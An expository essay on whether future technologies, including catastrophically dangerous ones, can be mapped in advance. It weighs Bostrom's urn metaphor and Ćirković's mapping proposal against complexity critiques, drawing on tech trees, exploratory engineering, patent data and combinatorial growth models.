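# Can the Space of Future Technologies Be Mapped? The Complexity Critique of Technological Forecasting and the Burden of Proof

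## What a map of future technologies would be, and how the dispute arose

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to build and what will come of it. A forecaster may predict when a single device will reach the market, but some writers have proposed something much larger, a technology map. It would describe part of the technology space, which is the set of all technologies that anyone could build, including those nobody has thought of yet. The map would show which technologies are possible, which depend on others, and sometimes which are dangerous. Writers disagree about whether anyone could draw a useful one. The dispute grew out of a debate about catastrophic risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened in the journal Global Policy.

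### The urn and the black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) pictures human creativity as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People also cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

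Bostrom's main illustration comes from nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody knew then how hard a nuclear bomb would be to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass. He argues that any able student could then have destroyed a city, that a few people would have done so, and that closing physics departments or confiscating window panes would not have stopped them for long.

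Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.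 According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Bertrand Russell expressed an early version of this worry in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Japan.

A technology could do this kind of damage in several ways. It could let individuals cause mass destruction, as in the example of the battery and the glass. It could give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. It could give many people reason to do things that are each slightly harmful but together ruinous, as in a far worse form of global warming. Or it could carry a hidden danger that someone sets off by accident. Bostrom cites the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 as evidence that experts can miss such a danger. The physicists who had designed the bomb and were about to detonate it calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15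 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

The contentious part of the paper is its discussion of what to do about this. Bostrom finds a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", since inventive activity would have to nearly stop everywhere. He concludes that general protection would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist now, and he sketches a version in which everyone on Earth wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He leaves open whether such protection would be worth its drawbacks. Many readers will think it would not, and will want to know if there is an alternative.

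### Looking into the urn

Milan Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, offers one. Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade, and his short comment appeared in the same journal. He objects that the urn makes invention look like an essentially random process, so that all anyone can do is wait for a dangerous ball and then police its use. He would start earlier: look into the urn, find the black balls, and presumably leave them there. That means working out how technologies depend on one another, examining the result for threats to civilisation and for means of protection, and only then deciding whether to suppress anything. Ćirković thinks the mapping and the examination belong in any programme of protection, even one that bans nothing. (The comment's other proposal, to shrink the number of people whom totalitarianism radicalises, is a separate matter.)

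Bostrom and Ćirković are closer than the urn metaphor suggests. Bostrom also defends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he concedes that this makes no sense if the colour of every ball comes as a surprise. He therefore amends the metaphor, suggesting that the balls may have textures that give a clue to their colour, or that elastic bands may join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. He adds that the urn must be "highly tubular", because some technologies have to come before others, and no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes. On this basis he advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and this advice already relies on a partial map of future technologies. Ćirković acknowledges the amendment in a footnote,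 as a mild deviation from the original metaphor. He proposes making the survey a research programme in its own right, and carrying it out before surveillance is introduced.

The form he has in mind is the tech tree, a diagram that links each technology to those people need first. In *Technology Trees*, a study of four historical strategy games, Ghys (2012) traces the idea to a 1980 board game called Civilization, and its first use in a video game to Sid Meier's Civilization (1991). A tech tree is a directed graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. Some arrows are joined by an "and", as in Civilization IV, where the compass requires both iron working and sailing. Others are joined by an "or", as with animal husbandry, which requires either hunting or agriculture. The difference matters because a missing prerequisite can block a whole branch if it is part of an "and", but not if an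 alternative is available.

Game trees are easy to draw because the designer decides what is true in the game. Soren Johnson, the lead designer of Civilization IV, told Ghys that he wrote about 80 innovations on slips of paper, pinned them to a cork board and joined them with rubber bands. Small liberties add up along a chain of innovations. In one chain that Ghys traces, a player who never discovers mysticism can never build robots. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has compiled a tree of real inventions, from stone tools to robotaxis. In *The Universal Tech Tree*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he puts it at more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links. Those links come from history, however, and he says that nobody can extrapolate from the tree to the next big technology. The map Ćirković wants would have to include technologies that no one has invented yet.

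### Four kinds of claim

People who argue about whether the future of technology is knowable often have different things in mind. A map of future technologies could contain claims about what is possible, which technologies depend on which others, when a technology will arrive, and what it will do to society. Some of these claims are harder to get right than others, as the aeroplane shows.

A forecaster can have good reasons to think a technology is possible before anyone has built it, as the English engineer George Cayley did with flight. Earlier would-be aviators copied birds and expected flapping wings to provide both lift and thrust. Cayley instead proposed that a shaped wing supply the lift and something else the thrust, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains. He could then reason about each problem separately, and in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) he correctly predicted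 that people would fly, declaring himself "perfectly confident" of it.

Cayley did nearly as well on dependency. He wrote that the only thing lacking was a "first mover" that gave more power for its weight than muscles do. This is a good claim of its kind because it specifies what the engine must achieve and leaves the design open. But it was incomplete. The Wright brothers had to work out how to control an aircraft in the air as well as how to power it, and they drew heavily on their experience in the bicycle trade. According to Fortier-Dubois's essay, their machine drove its propellers through a chain borrowed from bicycles. Cayley could not have drawn that link, since the modern bicycle dates only from 1885. He may not have needed to, because some other drive might have served. The historical record shows which links inventors used, but a map of the future has to separate the ones they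 could not have avoided from the ones they happened to use.

Forecasts of timing were much less accurate. Cayley expected flight "soon", but it came some 94 years after he wrote, on 17 December 1903 (Library of Congress, *The Wright Brothers History Takes Wing at the Library*, 2023). Wilbur Wright, who was as well placed to judge as almost anyone alive, erred in the other direction. In a 1908 speech, reprinted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he confessed that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, two years before the brothers flew.

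In a letter of June 1917, during the third year of the First World War, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars "practically impossible" (Futility Closet, *Forward and Back*, 2015). They reasoned that governments would see that surprise attacks could no longer win. The French Peace Society agreed and gave them medals. Cayley's guess about how aircraft would be used was far better. He foresaw families and goods travelling by air at 20 to 100 miles per hour, more safely than by water. Perhaps it is easier to foresee how people will use a machine than how governments will respond to it. One case cannot settle that, and this one is biased, since people still quote Cayley on flight because he turned out to be right.

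### What a map leaves open

A tech tree does not include dates. It was already true in 1809 that an aeroplane would need a light engine, but this gave no clue whether to expect the aeroplane in 1820 or in 1950. So a poor record at dating inventions does not by itself count against mapping them. The missing dates do, however, make a map less useful than it may look. Someone who wants a vaccine to arrive before an engineered pathogen has to compare how fast work is moving on two branches that may share few links, and a map without dates does not show this.

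A map also does not commit its maker to technological determinism, the belief that innovation drives social change and follows an inevitable course. Tech trees in games are deterministic, and Johnson defends this by arguing that players need to know what they will get for their investment. Ćirković calls the issue "completely orthogonal" to his proposal. He points out that a map could contain probabilities. Even a deterministic map might show where it is relatively safe to go, but whether anyone arrives there would still depend on culture and on who the dangerous actors are.

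This answer works well for possibility and dependency, but less well for danger, which is what Ćirković wants the map for. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that a technology's destructive power depends partly on the society that has it. Fire is much easier to live with where there are fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Bostrom's definition of a black ball also depends on society, since a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation *by default*, under present institutions. To identify the black balls, a mapmaker therefore needs claims about society, the kind of claim the Wrights got wrong. These claims can be conditional, of the form "in a world with these institutions, this device would do that", which does not amount to determinism but does require much more than physics.

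### The dispute and its imagined critic

Ćirković proposes mapping the space of future technologies so that people can find dangerous ones before anyone builds them. According to the complexity critique, too many technologies and fields of knowledge interact for a long-range map to be feasible. Ćirković replies that people have often called things impossible that soon became routine, and that the burden of proof lies with whoever says the map cannot exist.

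No actual critic took part in this exchange. Ćirković introduces the objection with the words "A critic might argue", gives it one paragraph, cites nobody who holds it, and begins his answer in the next. An objection in the words of the person about to answer it is seldom at its strongest. Better versions have to come from people who hold related views for reasons of their own:

- Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued that no one can predict by scientific methods how human knowledge will grow.
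- Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, argued that to predict a radically new concept is already to have it.
- David Deutsch, a physicist, argues that nobody can foresee the content of knowledge that nobody has yet created.
- Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, holds that the possible uses of things are "unprestatable", which means that no one can list them in advance, even in principle.
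- Nielsen holds that the space of possible future technologies is far greater than anyone can hope to explore.
- David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues that danger can arise from the way technologies combine.

These arguments were not written in response to Ćirković, and most predate his paper by years or decades. Nielsen takes the Vulnerable World Hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) also accepts much of Bostrom's worry, but replaces the urn with a landscape that a robot explores in search of rewards. The robot may fall into a trap, which corresponds to drawing a black ball. It may also dig so much, in places that are each safe, that the ground collapses. Similarly, white and grey balls could accumulate, with each new system depending on others,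 until one failure brings down the rest. Inspecting each ball separately would not reveal this danger.

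## The case that future technologies can be mapped

Ćirković uses car repair to explain how a map of future technologies could cover so much. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and when it breaks down, its owner may despair of finding out which of them failed and in what combination. He takes it to a mechanic rather than replacing every part or asking the manufacturer to monitor each one continuously. The mechanic works from a simplified picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to wear out, without having memorised every part. Some of that picture can be vague or intuitive without spoiling the repair. Ćirković offers this comparison as an answer to Bostrom's pessimism about a general halt to technology, arguing that mechanics repair cars every day even though car repair in general also looks unpromising.

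The analogy does show that a useful map can omit most of the detail. A coarse map, which covers classes of technology and their main links without describing individual designs, might be enough. But the mechanic knows which details he can ignore because the car already exists. Somebody designed it, similar cars have broken down before, and if his picture of it is wrong, the car will not start. Someone mapping technologies that nobody has built has much less to go on, and may leave out a detail that matters.

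Ćirković's other argument is that technology "must always be mappable", unlike highly abstract science or art. A branch of technology grows only as people develop, test and optimise it, even though an invention may look like one person's flash of genius. They can explain and justify each step, usually by pointing to existing or nearby technologies. This is a fair description of the steps engineers have already taken, but it is less clear that it helps with future ones. Every line of a mathematical proof is similarly explicit and follows from earlier lines, yet nobody can list next century's theorems.

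Some technologies depend on new scientific discoveries, as the atomic bomb depended on the discovery of nuclear fission. If nobody can map future science, nobody can map these technologies either. But a great many others may need only existing science, and engineers have a method for finding them.

### Exploratory engineering

The method is exploratory engineering, working out from known physics what devices are possible, without saying when or whether anyone will build them. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who named it, compares it in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) to the first phase of ordinary design, in which engineers settle the concept of a machine. However, LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory design leads to an understanding of what a future factory could produce, rather than to a product as ordinary design does.

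The result is a lower bound on what future engineers will be able to do. If a design would work with wide margins for error, they can do at least that well, even if they do it quite differently. In his reply to Garfinkel (1990) in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a debate in Whole Earth Review, Drexler says that the designer must avoid areas where the science is uncertain, or choose designs that would work anyway. *Theoretical Applied Science*, a page on the same method under another name, excludes wormholes because they depend on physics that is too new. It also excludes a dramatic improvement in long-range weather forecasting, which would have needed new science as well as new engineering.

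The method has some well-known successes. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* cites Alan Turing, who described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. It also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued in 1959 that the laws of physics would allow someone to write the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead.

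In *Eternity in six hours*, a far more ambitious example, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. They admit that it is easy to see that a device is compatible with known physics, but much harder to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. They therefore assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they will be able to automate any task.

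Much of the argument depends on these assumptions, as the size of the probe's payload shows. Armstrong and Sandberg take an upper limit of 500 tonnes from a cautious 1980 design. They settle on 30 grams after looking to nature, where a one-gram acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. By their figures, a fission rocket that can bring 30 grams to a stop from half the speed of light has a mass of about 31 tonnes, a ratio of roughly a million to one. At the same ratio, a 500-tonne payload would need a rocket of about 500 million tonnes. The case for probes that take few resources to launch therefore depends heavily on the premise that people will one day match the acorn. Armstrong and Sandberg do say that most of the steps have alternatives, so the project could still succeed if one failed.

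Ćirković considers this kind of work to be mapping already. Armstrong and Sandberg's paper includes a diagram, originally Drexler's, that shows known engineering techniques far short of known physical limits. Ćirković calls it a "zero-order trivialized outline" of what people should aim for. His picture of a finished map comes from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which a character can retrieve any invention from a database along with all the others it requires. The real research he cites is more modest. One aerospace study ranks technological alternatives using a method that can combine expert surveys, patent analysis and other techniques. The method presumably works only once somebody has listed the alternatives.

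### What the rocket equation could show

The standard example of exploratory engineering is spaceflight. A rocket has to carry its own propellant, and then more propellant to lift that propellant. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that describes the problem:

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Δv is the total change in speed the rocket can achieve, v_e is the speed at which the exhaust leaves it, m₀ is its mass with full tanks, and m₁ is its mass with empty tanks. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including an allowance for gravity and air resistance on the way up. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the ratio of full to empty mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. Propellant must therefore make up 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch, leaving 12 per cent for the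 tanks, engines and cargo. Gunpowder has an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, which gives a ratio of about 12,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels, unlike gunpowder, could get a rocket to orbit, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026).

Suppose that tanks and engines weigh 15 per cent as much as the propellant they serve. A 100-tonne rocket with 88 tonnes of propellant would need 13 tonnes of hardware but have only 12 tonnes left for it, so it could not reach orbit even without cargo. The solution is to drop hardware along the way. If the same 100 tonnes are split into two stages, each can add 4.7 kilometres per second at a mass ratio of 2.9. The first stage burns about 66 tonnes of propellant and drops 10 tonnes of hardware. The second starts at about 24.5 tonnes, burns 16 tonnes of propellant and has 2.4 tonnes of hardware, so 6 tonnes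 of cargo reach orbit.

People can calculate whether a rocket could reach the Moon without having a working rocket. The calculation takes a law of motion, the energy in a fuel and a rough idea of how light a tank can be. In the 1930s, members of the British Interplanetary Society did feasibility studies and argued that rockets could reach the Moon. As Drexler points out, people understood the physics of rockets well in the early 20th century, but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large ones.

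Like a tech tree, the equation includes no dates. It also leaves out cost, so it could not show that a Moon landing would take the resources of a superpower. Nor does it distinguish between uses, since the cargo can be a satellite, an astronaut or a bomb. The first rocket to reach space, in 1944, was a weapon, the German V-2. Arthur C. Clarke needed a separate argument to show that three satellites above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He made it about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched.

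Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the record might look worse if the failures were visible too. A worse problem for Ćirković is that nobody in 1903 knew about neutrons or fission. An exploratory engineer who followed the rules that year could have found the Moon rocket but would have missed the atomic bomb. Nielsen recalls that even when the bomb was nearly ready, Admiral William Leahy said it would never go off, despite having taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. Exploratory engineering can find the dangerous technologies that established science allows, but not those that depend on a discovery nobody has made.

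### Molecular machines

Drexler has applied the same reasoning to machines built with atomic precision, but people still disagree about this result. He proposes that tiny machines could hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them in a planned sequence to make larger products and more machines, an idea usually called molecular nanotechnology. He compares it to spaceflight, which physics showed to be possible decades before anyone achieved it.

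Drexler makes the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). He begins with scaling laws and the behaviour of molecules, goes on to bearings, gears and mechanical computers, and arrives at a complete manufacturing system. The last chapter works backwards from that system, through simpler machines that operate in an inert environment and then machines that operate in liquid, to building blocks that could assemble by random motion. This sequence is a small tech tree of the kind Ćirković wants.

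Chemists had objected before the book appeared. Simson Garfinkel, a science journalist, took Drexler's earlier designs to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the chemist Robert Silby complained that the designs treated molecules as rigid, when molecules vibrate and bend. Garfinkel added that a lone atom would stick to the arm that picked it up, and that no arm could bond with every fragment it met, since proteins can bond with only one or two. Another MIT chemist, Rick Danheiser, said some of the molecular rings in the drawings could not exist.

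Drexler answered these points. He wrote that everything vibrates and bends and machines work regardless, though he agreed that heat vibration becomes a crucial design issue at this scale and said he had analysed it. He said the arms would use specialised tools with standard handles, brought to them by something like a conveyor belt, and would not handle lone atoms. The rings, he argued, were unstable only where they could react with other molecules, and they would not meet such molecules inside the machine. Drexler telephoned Danheiser and reported that Danheiser agreed with him about the rings. Garfinkel was not persuaded, and asked how the parts would get onto the conveyor belt and how the machine would protect itself from stray molecules.

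He also objected to the form of the argument. "It is impossible to prove that something cannot exist," he wrote. If he showed that one arrangement of atoms would fail, Drexler could propose another. In Drexler's defence, a claim that some design will work does survive the failure of any one design, and Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the same feature when they say that their steps have alternatives. But this makes such claims very hard to test by criticism. Anyone can check the one equation and few numbers behind the result about rockets. A molecular factory has a great many parts, all of which must avoid unwanted reactions, so a chemist can reasonably doubt that it would work without being able to identify the fatal mistake.

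Later critics were blunter. In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley said that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, print this above his remark from eleven months earlier that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* takes a middle position. Living cells already build molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy, so some radical form of nanotechnology must be possible, but cells work on very different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. A coarse map could therefore include molecular manufacturing with some confidence, though Drexler's version of it is much less certain.

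Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2025 Drexler announced free software for designing such machines, and Mindplex's *Launching MSEP* (2025) describes a nanoscale gear that exists only in simulation because present chemistry cannot make it. This does not refute him, since exploratory engineering does not predict when a design will be built. But Drexler has also made forecasts with dates. According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he was the least accurate of seven futurists who made 30-year forecasts in 1995, having expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026.

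In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson, who calls Drexler one of his heroes, accepts that physical law allows this kind of manufacturing and expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong. He also thinks that some economic conclusions follow, such as shorter supply chains and factories not much bigger than their products. But he says we can learn little from the physics about how fast the technology will arrive. The physics is compatible with progress continuing at today's rate for a few more centuries, and also with progress slowing tenfold and taking millennia. Twenty-seven years after Drexler's first book, Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way and had one to three centuries to go. (At a steady pace his percentages give more like 60 to 240 years, but the guess is rough.) He warns against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance", and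 finds no argument in Drexler for a sudden arrival.

Hanson criticizes Drexler's social reasoning most harshly. Drexler expects that people with abundant goods would feel they had enough and would have little reason to fight, which Hanson considers wishful thinking. Hanson trusts Drexler's physics, but this social prediction repeats the Wright brothers' mistake, or something close to it.

### Does technology have a fixed order?

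Exploratory engineering is better at finding destinations than routes. For routes, mappers can point out that inventors often arrive independently at the same thing at about the same time. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give several examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton held that such multiple discoveries are the dominant pattern in science, and that it is the discoveries made only once that need special explanation.

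The three wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that the tech tree is "discovered, not forged", and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. In their view, people can delay a technology that offers large and quick advantages, but cannot forgo it. If they are right, a map would have something fixed to describe.

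Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry, and Bell and Gray both came to the telephone through work on the telegraph. It is not so surprising that people who start from the same prior work take the same next step. These examples are good evidence that the next step is constrained and that losing any one inventor seldom matters much. They provide little evidence about later steps, because inventors will then be starting from different work.

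A better test is to compare societies that had no contact. Barnett and colleagues choose the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose civilisations had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, a concept of zero and tax-collecting bureaucracies. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI company, replies with examples of technologies that did not converge. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built long paved causeways. The ancient Greeks made a mechanical astronomical computer, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century. The Roman method of making concrete disappeared for nearly two millennia. A determinist could say that wheels and concrete eventually arrived everywhere. Drago answers that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because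 any missing technology can be said not to have arrived yet.

Drago agrees that technologies depend on one another, and that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution, but he denies that these links fix the whole sequence. Suppose that A must come before B, and C before D. Of the 24 possible orders for these four inventions, 6 satisfy both constraints. If B is a weapon and D is the defence against it, either can still come first. As Drago puts it, you do not need bigger arrows to build bigger shields. He cites renewable energy as a case where people deliberately changed the order by subsidising it before it could compete with fossil fuels. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit adds that a civilisation able to act with intention could navigate the technology tree, even if humanity is not well coordinated now.

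Ćirković has reason to hope that Drago is right, because if the order were completely fixed, a map would show people which dangers were coming but would not help them develop the defences first. His proposal needs a tree that is structured enough to describe but still lets people choose between branches.

### The danger of looking

Even if future technologies could be mapped, identifying a dangerous one may amount to discovering how to make it. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that would be almost impossible to govern. He imagines a planet where the sand is made of magnesium and the air puts out ordinary fires. Its inhabitants might never have seen a flame, and would find it absurd that their world could burn. But once they understood enough chemistry, they could easily start such a fire. Only their ignorance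 protects them, and a well-meant survey of the planet's dangers would remove that protection.

Nielsen thinks such recipes could exist even though nature has not stumbled on them, because chance explores a huge space of possibilities very slowly, whereas people who understand a subject can go straight to the dangerous part. A programme to look for black balls would be a deliberate search of this kind, and scientists may find it hard to stop at a suspicion, since proving that a recipe works is an interesting puzzle. A hint may also be enough for someone else to work out the recipe. Nielsen tells of a leading American designer of nuclear weapons who said in an interview that there was a very simple way to make a bomb, but would not describe it fully. A physicist who read this went on to work out a design. Nielsen suspects that warnings about AI similarly inspired some of the founders of the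 leading AI companies.

Drexler answered, in the debate with Garfinkel, that competition made nanotechnology effectively inevitable, so people needed to understand it in time to form sensible policies. Simultaneous invention gives this argument some force, because if one group declines to look for something, another may soon find it. The argument is weaker when nobody else is close to finding the danger, and an early warning also reaches the people who would misuse the information.

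A mapper can do better by separating knowing that a technology is possible from being able to make it. Tsiolkovsky's readers could learn that a rocket would reach space, but it took four decades for anyone to build one. When a technology is hard to make, that delay gives people time to prepare. Nielsen's recipes are frightening because the delay is so short. For these, a mapper could record what a class of technology would require without working out a design.

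The story of the bomb suggests how such a map might be useful. Readers of the design still needed plutonium to build a bomb, and an international treaty controls its distribution. In a tech tree, plutonium is an "and" prerequisite, so guarding it works whatever else people know. A mapper could search for prerequisites that are hard to obtain and easy to monitor, and tell governments to guard them without completing the recipe. Some dangers may have no such prerequisite. On Nielsen's planet, magnesium is everywhere, and anyone who proposed a precaution would have to explain the danger.

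## The case that there are too many interactions to map

Ćirković imagines a critic who argues that the space of possible technologies has too many parameters for anyone ever to map. The critic also argues that if nobody has predicted a technology so far, its connection with existing knowledge must be "tenuous and indirect at best", so a map drawn from existing knowledge would miss it. The biggest threats, on this view, may work through society rather than come from a spectacular device like Bostrom's bomb made of a battery and some glass. For instance, advances in neurotechnology might distort public debate worldwide, as deepfakes do now but far more severely. The critic adds that modelling such a scenario could be exponentially difficult and therefore too expensive for a long time.

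This is a practical objection. Kauffman claims that nobody could list the possibilities even in principle, but Ćirković's critic claims only that mapping them would take more work than anyone could do. Whether that is true depends on how many interactions there are and how much of the space a map would have to cover.

### Are unpredicted technologies far from what people know?

The critic's weakest claim is the one about tenuous connections. Some technologies go unpredicted because they depend on undiscovered science, as the atomic bomb did in 1903, but others may go unpredicted because nobody looked for them. Ćirković is proposing a survey that nobody has carried out, so the lack of predictions so far is poor evidence about what the survey would find.

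Patent records also count against the claim. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examines US patents from 1790 to 2010. Examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, choosing from about 161,000 codes. In the early 19th century, almost every patent contained a technology that no earlier patent had. After about 1870 this became much less common, while the number of patents kept climbing. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, widely regarded as a breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of which belong to the same broad class.

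Some of this closeness comes from hindsight. When examiners introduce a code, they also apply it to older patents, so the record can date a technology to long before anyone recognized it as a technology. But hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

An invention can be close to existing knowledge and still be very hard to foresee, because even when all its parts are familiar, the number of possible combinations is huge. Its importance may also depend on another invention that does not yet exist. The economist Nathan Rosenberg makes this point in *Perpetual Uncertainty*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston article that lists the telephone, the transistor, the computer and the gas turbine among the technologies whose uses leading scientists and businesspeople failed to anticipate. The laser transformed long-distance telephony, but only in combination with optical fibre. The critic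 would therefore do better to argue that too many possible technologies are close to existing knowledge than to claim that unpredicted technologies are remote from it.

### Counting the combinations

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) sorts 97 per cent of US patents into 1,757 technology domains. If any two domains might interact, a mapper has this many pairs to consider:

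1,757 × 1,756 / 2 = 1,542,646

The number of triples is 1,757 × 1,756 × 1,755 / 6, or about 902 million. There are about 396 billion groups of four.

Suppose an analyst needs an hour for each combination and works 2,000 hours a year. The pairs would take about 770 years of work, a large but ordinary research programme that 77 analysts could finish in a decade. Surveying every triple would be hopeless at this pace, since it would take about 450,000 years of work, and the groups of four would take about 200 million. The strength of the critic's objection to the proposal therefore depends on how many technologies typically have to combine to produce a danger.

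The number of pairs to examine also depends on how finely the mapper divides technology. The US patent system has 474 broad classes, which form 112,101 pairs, and 161,000 detailed codes, which form about 13 billion. Using the broad classes leaves far fewer pairs to examine but produces a less detailed map.

### When inventions become ingredients

These sums treat the list of technologies as fixed, but people can use each new invention as a part of later ones. Kauffman's term for everything that people can make in one step from what already exists is the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple mathematical version of the idea (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

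M_{t+1} = (1 − μ) × M_t + Σ α_i × C(M_t, i), summed from i = 2 to i = M_t

M_t is the number of objects that exist at step t. μ is the fraction of them that disappears at each step, through extinction or obsolescence. C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of M_t, and α_i is the fraction of those choices that yield a new object. The sum covers pairs, triples and so on, up to the combination of all M_t objects.

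In the most extreme case, nothing disappears (μ = 0) and every combination works (α_i = 1). If there are two objects at the start, they form one pair, so the next step has 3 objects. Three objects form three pairs and one triple, for a total of 7. Seven objects form 120 combinations, for a total of 127. One step later there are about 10^38 objects, and the total after that has more than 10^37 digits. The equation counts old combinations again at every step, but correcting for this makes little difference. The sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17.

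In reality most combinations fail, and large ones presumably fail more often. Cortês and colleagues therefore let each added component cut the chance of success by a constant factor. If the factor is 100, one pair in a hundred works and one triple in ten thousand. The number of objects then barely grows for a long time, and the explosion comes after 144 steps instead of 5. A factor of 10 delays it to step 18, and a factor of 1,000 to step 1,392. Making combination ten times harder postpones the explosion roughly tenfold but doesn't prevent it, because a new object can replace an old one in combinations that were already possible, so each addition makes the next one come sooner. Unless the rate of obsolescence is very finely tuned, obsolescence either wipes out all the objects or soon stops mattering.

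Another version of the equation is more troubling for forecasters. People often improve an invention without combining it with anything, so Cortês and colleagues add a term for new objects that come from a single old one. In their example, each object yields an improved version at a rate of 1 per cent per step, while only one combination in a million works. With 10 objects, improvement adds 0.1 objects per step and combination adds about 0.001, so measured growth is a steady 1 per cent. With 17 objects, improvement adds 0.17 per step and combination already adds 0.13. Soon afterwards, at around step 210, combination far exceeds improvement. The smooth growth before then gives "essentially no warning", because the contribution from combination, although it roughly doubles with every new object, is too small to notice until just before it dominates.

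### Has invention exploded?

The equation treats a combination as a success or a failure depending only on its size, and puts no limit on how many combinations inventors can try. How well the equation describes real technology is an open question. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) test a model of this kind on 2,000 years of world GDP and on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. They interpret the Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion that followed a long period of stasis.

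The patent record alone shows much slower growth than the explosion in the TAP equation. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) finds that the number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, while the number of technology codes has grown only linearly. The paper reproduces both trends with a model in which inventors combine codes to make patents, but the patents do not become new codes. The explosion requires products to become ingredients for later ones, and judging by the number of codes, this seems to happen slowly.

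Bellina and colleagues also warn against using such curves to predict when an explosion will happen. They recall an old calculation of when the world's population would become infinite. With the data of their times, Charlemagne would have expected this in 300 years and Napoleon in 30.

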